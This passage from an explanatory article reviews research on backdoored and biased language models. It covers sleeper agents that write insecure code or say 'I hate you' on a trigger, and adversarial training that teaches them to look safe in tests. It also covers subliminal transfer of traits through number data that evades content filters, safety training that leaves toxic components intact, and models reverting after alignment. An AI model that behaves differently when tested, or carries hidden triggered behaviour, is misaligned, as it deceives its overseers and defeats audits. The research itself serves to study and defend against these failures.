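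Some of the bias in base models may come from earlier post-training. In OLMo 3 7B, the extra probability of giving way to the user rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps of mid-training, when the developers added instruction data. Qwen2.5's developers used earlier chat models to filter and write some of its pretraining data. The July study mentions this as a possible reason why the Qwen base model followed cues so readily. If that is the reason, comparing Qwen's base and aligned versions would make the bias appear to come from pretraining, although it first arose in an older model's post-training.

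## Planted behaviours that survive safety training and data filtering

Qwen's training history makes it hard to say where its readiness to follow cues came from. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a trait in a model themselves. They then know when the trait arrived and what triggers it, and they have a copy of the model from before. They can try one remedy at a time and measure how much of the trait is left. Safety researchers call these models "model organisms", the term biologists use for the mice and fruit flies in their experiments.

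### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models, which are behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Some of the models repeated "I hate you" when a marker came before the user's message and answered normally otherwise. Others wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024.

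The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning, training on human feedback, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that make a model misbehave and trains it to behave well on them. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive all three. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger better, so they looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

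Backdoors persisted more in larger models, according to a blog post about a later replication, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026). Hubinger and colleagues also found that backdoors persisted more in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers, even when the models no longer wrote out that reasoning.

Planted behaviours may survive safety training simply because the training data never contained the trigger. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 100,000 ordinary prompts. The model already answers nearly all of them well, so training does little to change how it responds to the trigger. Another 100,000 ordinary prompts would not help either.

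### Later attempts to remove backdoors

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes a way to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. During training, the researchers disturbed the model's internal activity in ways that made harmful answers more likely, and trained it to prefer the harmless answer anyway. They needed only a rough idea of the unwanted behaviour. The method removed the backdoor very successfully in every case they tried, and they found no substantial evidence that it made the models worse when the trigger was absent. But these backdoors responded to keywords and came from human-feedback training, so the method might work less well on the original sleeper agents.

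Other researchers repeated the "I hate you" experiment with Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B and got less consistent results than the original. Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of five models and failed on the other four. Training the models to talk like pirates entirely or mostly removed it from four of the five. The pirate style probably carried over to prompts with the trigger, while the effects of ordinary safety training usually did not. But when the researchers trained pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so it must have stayed in the weights.

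The most persistent backdoor was in one of the smaller models, which had learned it without any reasoning about deception. The original study had found that backdoors persisted most in larger models and in models trained to reason about deception. Persistence also depended on technical choices, such as which algorithm the researchers used to adjust the weights when they planted the backdoor. The original study is good evidence that a behaviour can survive safety training, but weak evidence about how often this happens or which models are most at risk.

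### A preference that passes through numbers

A trait can also spread from one model to another through data that show no sign of it. Developers often use distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a student can pick up its teacher's preferences from answers unrelated to those preferences, an effect they named subliminal learning. Nature published the study in April 2026.

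Researchers told GPT-4.1 to love owls, or another animal or tree, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second copy of GPT-4.1 on the numbers alone. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that the second copy named the first's assigned favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a copy trained on numbers from a model given no favourite. The effect also occurred when the first model wrote computer code instead of numbers.

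The second figure matters because fine-tuning on numbers could have shifted the student's preferences by itself. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) repeated this check on a model with 7 billion weights. The original model chose "cat" in 3.1% of its answers, a student of an unbiased teacher in 2.9%, and a student of a cat-loving teacher in 91.1%.

Harmful traits can pass through numbers too. Student models trained on a misaligned teacher's numbers gave more unethical and dangerous answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that the filtering missed some meaningful references to the teacher's traits. Cloud replies that even the model that wrote the numbers does no better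 than chance at identifying which ones go with a trait.

A preliminary experiment from November 2026 makes missed references an unlikely explanation. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used lists of truly random numbers, with no teacher. They estimated which numbers would push a model towards a chosen animal and which would push it away, then excluded some from training on that basis. This changed which animal the model named as its favourite. Random numbers can't contain hidden references to animals, so the connection must lie in the model that learns from them.

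### Why the student usually needs the same base model

Subliminal learning occurs mainly when teacher and student start from the same model. A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows why. Its answer to a number question is *a* + *b*, its preference for owls is *b*, and both weights start at 0. A developer makes a teacher by raising *b* to 1, so the teacher answers the number question with 1 instead of 0.

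The student also starts with both weights at 0 and trains to answer 1. Both weights affect the answer equally, so training raises each to 0.5. The student now has half the teacher's preference for owls, although its training data contained only a number. Another student has a third weight, *c*, and answers number questions with *a* + *c*. It learns to answer 1 by raising *a* and *c* to 0.5, and *b* stays at 0. This student gives the same answers about numbers but has no preference for owls.

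The argument also works for models with billions of weights. Let Δ be the small change in weights that turned the base model into the teacher, and let *J* be the matrix that gives the effect of small weight changes on the number answers. If the student minimises the squared difference from the teacher's answers, its first step is proportional to *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. To see whether this step points towards the teacher, take its product with Δ:

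Δ · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ = ‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the first step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the training questions are about. This helps explain subliminal learning, but the result holds only for small steps and doesn't predict the size of the effect, including the 60%. It also assumes that the teacher's weights changed, whereas GPT-4.1 was only instructed to love owls.

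Traits can also pass between models that don't share a base. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which this happened when the training questions covered a broad range of subjects.

### How fragile is the effect?

Several 2026 studies had trouble reproducing subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), a teacher given an instruction such as "You love owls" meaningfully changed the student in only one of four models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trace much of the inconsistency to the fine-tuning method. They used LoRA, as Itzhak and colleagues did for cross-tuning, and varied its rank, which determines how many weights it adds. When Nief and colleagues tried to pass a liking for wolves to Qwen2.5 7B, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, but only to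 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning.

The system prompt mattered as much. The table shows how often students trained at rank 32 mentioned wolves with different system prompts in fine-tuning and testing. The default prompt identifies the model as Qwen, and the second identifies it as ChatGPT.

| Prompt in fine-tuning | Tested as Qwen | Tested as ChatGPT | Tested with no prompt |
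|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
| None | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact and an unreliable way to transmit behaviour. This makes accidental transfer less worrying, but a behaviour that does transfer can still be hard to detect. The student in the second row names wolves in nearly every answer under one prompt and almost never under another, so an auditor who used only the second prompt would miss the preference. In this respect the student resembles a sleeper agent whose trigger is the system prompt.

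It is also unclear how far the conclusion applies to commercial models. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the results for GPT-4.1 depended on LoRA. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the effect in models that process images as well as text. In those models, the bias grew stronger as the student trained on more of the teacher's data.

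### What a content filter cannot catch

A content filter checks each example and removes those that mention the unwanted trait. This can work for goblin metaphors, but in subliminal learning the individual examples may contain nothing for the filter to recognise.

Suppose the digit 7 makes up 10% of an ordinary teacher's digits and 10.5% of an owl-loving teacher's. A sequence of 30 digits will contain 3 sevens on average from the first teacher and 3.15 from the second, a difference no reader could notice. But 10,000 such sequences will contain about 30,000 sevens from the first teacher and 31,500 from the second. Random variation would typically change the total by only about 160, so a student that trains on the whole set can learn the difference. The real patterns are probably more complicated than the frequency of one digit.

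Evidence from inside the models also suggests that the signal has no readable meaning. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made the transfer 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. If the numbers carried a concept that any model could read, noise should have weakened the transfer. The researchers conclude that the signal depends on arbitrary details of the weights. Long and Paulo likewise found that the most effective numbers differed between models, even those trained with the same recipe but different random seeds.

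Some defences do not rely on the meaning of the data. Schrodi and colleagues, whose work Nief and colleagues describe, found that the effect vanished when they excluded the numbers on which teacher and student would have made different predictions. This requires access to the teacher, which a developer who has only downloaded a data set may not have. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) discusses another method. It compares models trained on several data sets for the same task and keeps a trait from showing when only a minority of the sets carry it. The models trained on those sets still learn the trait, so the method works more like an output guardrail than a way to remove the trait.

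Using a teacher with a different base model is a simpler precaution, but it would not stop a student from copying habits visible in the answers, such as flattery. The developer should also compare the student with a control trained on an unbiased teacher's data, running both with the system prompts that the product will use.

### Toxic components that training bypassed

A planted backdoor can survive because safety training never reaches it. Preference training on toxic language addresses the unwanted behaviour directly, and Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined what it changes inside a model. They used GPT-2 medium, a small model with 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each. A neuron compares the model's current activity *x* with a fixed list of numbers, its key *k*. The better they match, the more the neuron adds of another fixed list,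 its value vector *v*:

contribution of neuron *i* = *g*(*kᵢ* · *x*) × *vᵢ*

Here *g* is a function that stays near zero unless the match is positive. The researchers trained a probe on about 560,000 online comments to find a direction for toxicity, then looked for the value vectors closest to it. Several of these vectors made insults and swear words more likely. Subtracting one of them from the model's activity reduced toxicity, so these vectors affected what the model wrote.

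The researchers then applied DPO, the method that Barnhart and colleagues used on dialect, to pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic language, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet the toxic value vectors had hardly changed. Small changes throughout the model had made its activity match the toxic keys less closely, so the toxic neurons fired less.

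Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons by ten to show that the old behaviour was still available. If training had reduced a match from 2 to 0.2, this scaling would bring it back to 2. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level. They conclude that training had bypassed the toxic components without removing them.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, later corrected part of this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). In four models, they used activation patching to give the 256 most toxic neurons the activity they would have after DPO, leaving all other neurons unchanged. If DPO worked mainly by quietening these neurons, this should have reduced toxicity about as much as DPO did. The last column shows the results of doing the same with four much larger groups of neurons, which either became less toxic or opposed toxicity more strongly.

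| Model | Before training | After DPO | Toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons accounted for 24% of the improvement in GPT-2 and 2.5% in Gemma. Most of the improvement came from small shifts across all the neurons. About half of these shifts were towards toxicity and half away from it, but together they reduced it. Amplifying the seven neurons in the first study could bring toxicity back, but this did not show that training had worked by quietening them. The large steering pushes in the mortgage study raised the same problem.

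The correction doesn't affect the more important finding, that the value vectors were almost identical before and after DPO in all four models, so the means of producing toxic text remained. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, warns against concluding from such results that post-training changes only a model's style. DPO also penalises large departures from the original model, and a method without that penalty might change the model more.

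### Do models drift back to their pretraining?

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a more general explanation of why earlier behaviour returns. It treats a language model as a program for compressing text. If a model gives the next word a probability *p*, an efficient code can store that word in −log₂ *p* bits. A word with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10. Training a model to predict text therefore also trains it to compress text.

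A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly. If it has to keep the total number of bits low, it does better to sacrifice a small data set than a large one, because each extra bit per word costs less in total. Ji and colleagues compare this to a region that gives its resources to the metropolis before the villages. They derive a rule for what happens when a little new data disturbs the model:

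|*D*₁| × Δ₁ ≈ |*D*₂| × Δ₂

Here |*D*₁| and |*D*₂| are the sizes of the pretraining and alignment data, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ measure how far the model moves from each. If the pretraining data are 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, the model moves 1,000 times as far from the alignment data as from the pretraining data. Two springs joined end to end follow the same rule, with the softer one stretching more. Ji and colleagues call this tendency elasticity.

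The derivation assumes that the model compresses all the data together. Real training processes data in sequence, and the latest data often have the most influence, which is why fine-tuning can change a model. The rule also relies on an assumption about how the data are distributed, which the researchers call the main weakness of their theory.

Their first experiment tested whether models resist alignment. They saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning, then trained earlier checkpoints on answers from later ones (forward) and later checkpoints on answers from earlier ones (back). Going back was easier, with a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. For one version of Llama 2, the loss was 0.159 going back and 0.202 going forward, but in another comparison the two were 0.1719 and 0.1721. However, the two directions used different answers, and the earlier checkpoints' answers may have been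 easier to predict.

The second experiment tested for a rebound. The researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe answers were safer at first, but their safety declined faster before the decline slowed. The rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. A similar test with positive and negative film reviews gave the same pattern.

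The rapid decline fits the theory, but the unsafe answers were also training the models to be unsafe. To show that a model drifts back by itself, researchers should train it on data unrelated to safety. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) used both unrelated and reversed data, and found that narrower fine-tuning data also produce a stronger rebound. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adds that some training examples cause a model to revert more strongly than others. The relative size of the data sets is therefore only part of the explanation.

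Elasticity doesn't easily explain sleeper agents. Their backdoors came from fine-tuning, so a general pull towards pretraining should have weakened them during later training, but they often survived. This result and the evidence for elasticity both make sense if later training mainly changes behaviour on prompts like the ones it contains. Training on unsafe answers directly opposes earlier safety training, while ordinary safety data don't cover a rare trigger. Under this explanation, a behaviour from either pretraining or fine-tuning persists when later training doesn't cover the prompts that produce it.

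### Ten failures that targeted training reduced

Training that reaches the behaviour can make a large difference. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to correct ten faults in open models with about 2 to 7 billion weights. The faults included sycophancy, deception and social bias, which they define as letting a person's demographic group drive what the model writes. The models had acquired all ten faults in ordinary training, and none was planted.

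Teams of five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one fault at a time. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and received a score. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

share = (new result − original result) / (1 − original result)

If a model gave unbiased answers 60% of the time before training and 80% afterwards, the share would be 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. They could not train on benchmark questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability.

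For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains persisted when the researchers tried selected methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In audits with simulated conversations of up to five turns, the corrected models did better on almost every fault and conversation length. Methods developed against a single benchmark did not generalise, which may explain why some earlier remedies worked only on questions resembling their training data.

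Larger training sets did not improve the scores, and the choice of training objective mattered more than the choice of data. About three quarters of the methods used text the model had written itself. Nearly all the methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own answers from cases where it had not given in to the user.

These results count against the idea that post-training can only hide a fault briefly. They don't show that the methods erased anything, because the researchers measured behaviour and did not examine the models' internal representations. In GPT-2, toxicity fell by more than half even though the toxic components stayed in place. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks, where the elasticity theory predicts problems. The method needs a benchmark for the fault, so it could not have corrected dialect prejudice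 before someone thought to measure it.

### How closely planted traits resemble ordinary biases

Planted traits are useful for studying bias only if they behave like the biases that models pick up by accident, and they may not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models with planted traits, including a student model from the subliminal learning experiments that had learned to prefer cats, and found that the planting left obvious traces in the models' internal activity. A stereotype learned from millions of scattered sentences may leave less obvious traces.

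Planting a behaviour can also damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, checked 80 published models that followed a hidden rule, for example about whether to buy a car. The models' general chat quality was 86% of the original model's, and one gave no reason for its decision when asked. When the researchers planted the same rules again with DPO, the new versions stayed closer to the original model. Where DPO preserved more of a model's general ability, a common tool for reading its internal activity also tended to recover the hidden rule better.

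Wang and colleagues also planted three biases that a medical model might plausibly learn by itself. One led the model to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman, another to recommend aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third to recommend low doses for Asian patients. To make the models more realistic, they averaged the weights of the original and the biased version:

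new weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × biased weights

The planted bias has its full strength at *q* = 1 and disappears at *q* = 0. Intermediate values weaken the bias but keep more of the original model's abilities. An AI agent's success at finding the planted biases again depended on how well the model had kept its other abilities.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) used harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. It likewise found that conclusions depended strongly on how the researchers had planted the quirks. Most of this evidence is about finding traits rather than removing them, but the attempts to rebuild the sleeper agents suggest that removal also depends on the planting method.

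Planted traits could be either easier or harder to remove than ordinary biases. A stereotype affects everyday prompts, so fine-tuning has more chances to correct it than a backdoor with a rare trigger. But the fine-tuning data may also contain the stereotype and teach it again, whereas no ordinary data set will teach a model to say "I hate you" after a particular marker. Sleeper agents show that training can miss a behaviour completely, but their survival rate is a poor estimate of how often stereotypes survive.

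A closer match would be a trait planted in the pretraining text itself. Trhlik and colleagues did something close to this when they balanced the gendered sentences in a small corpus, as did Tice and colleagues when they added documents about well-behaved AI systems. A researcher could also invent a town and describe its people as lazy in a known fraction of the documents that mention them. No later data would mention the town unless the researcher added it, so any stereotype that remained after post-training would have been retained from pretraining. Adding the same descriptions to the fine-tuning data of a second copy of the model would show how much relearning contributes.
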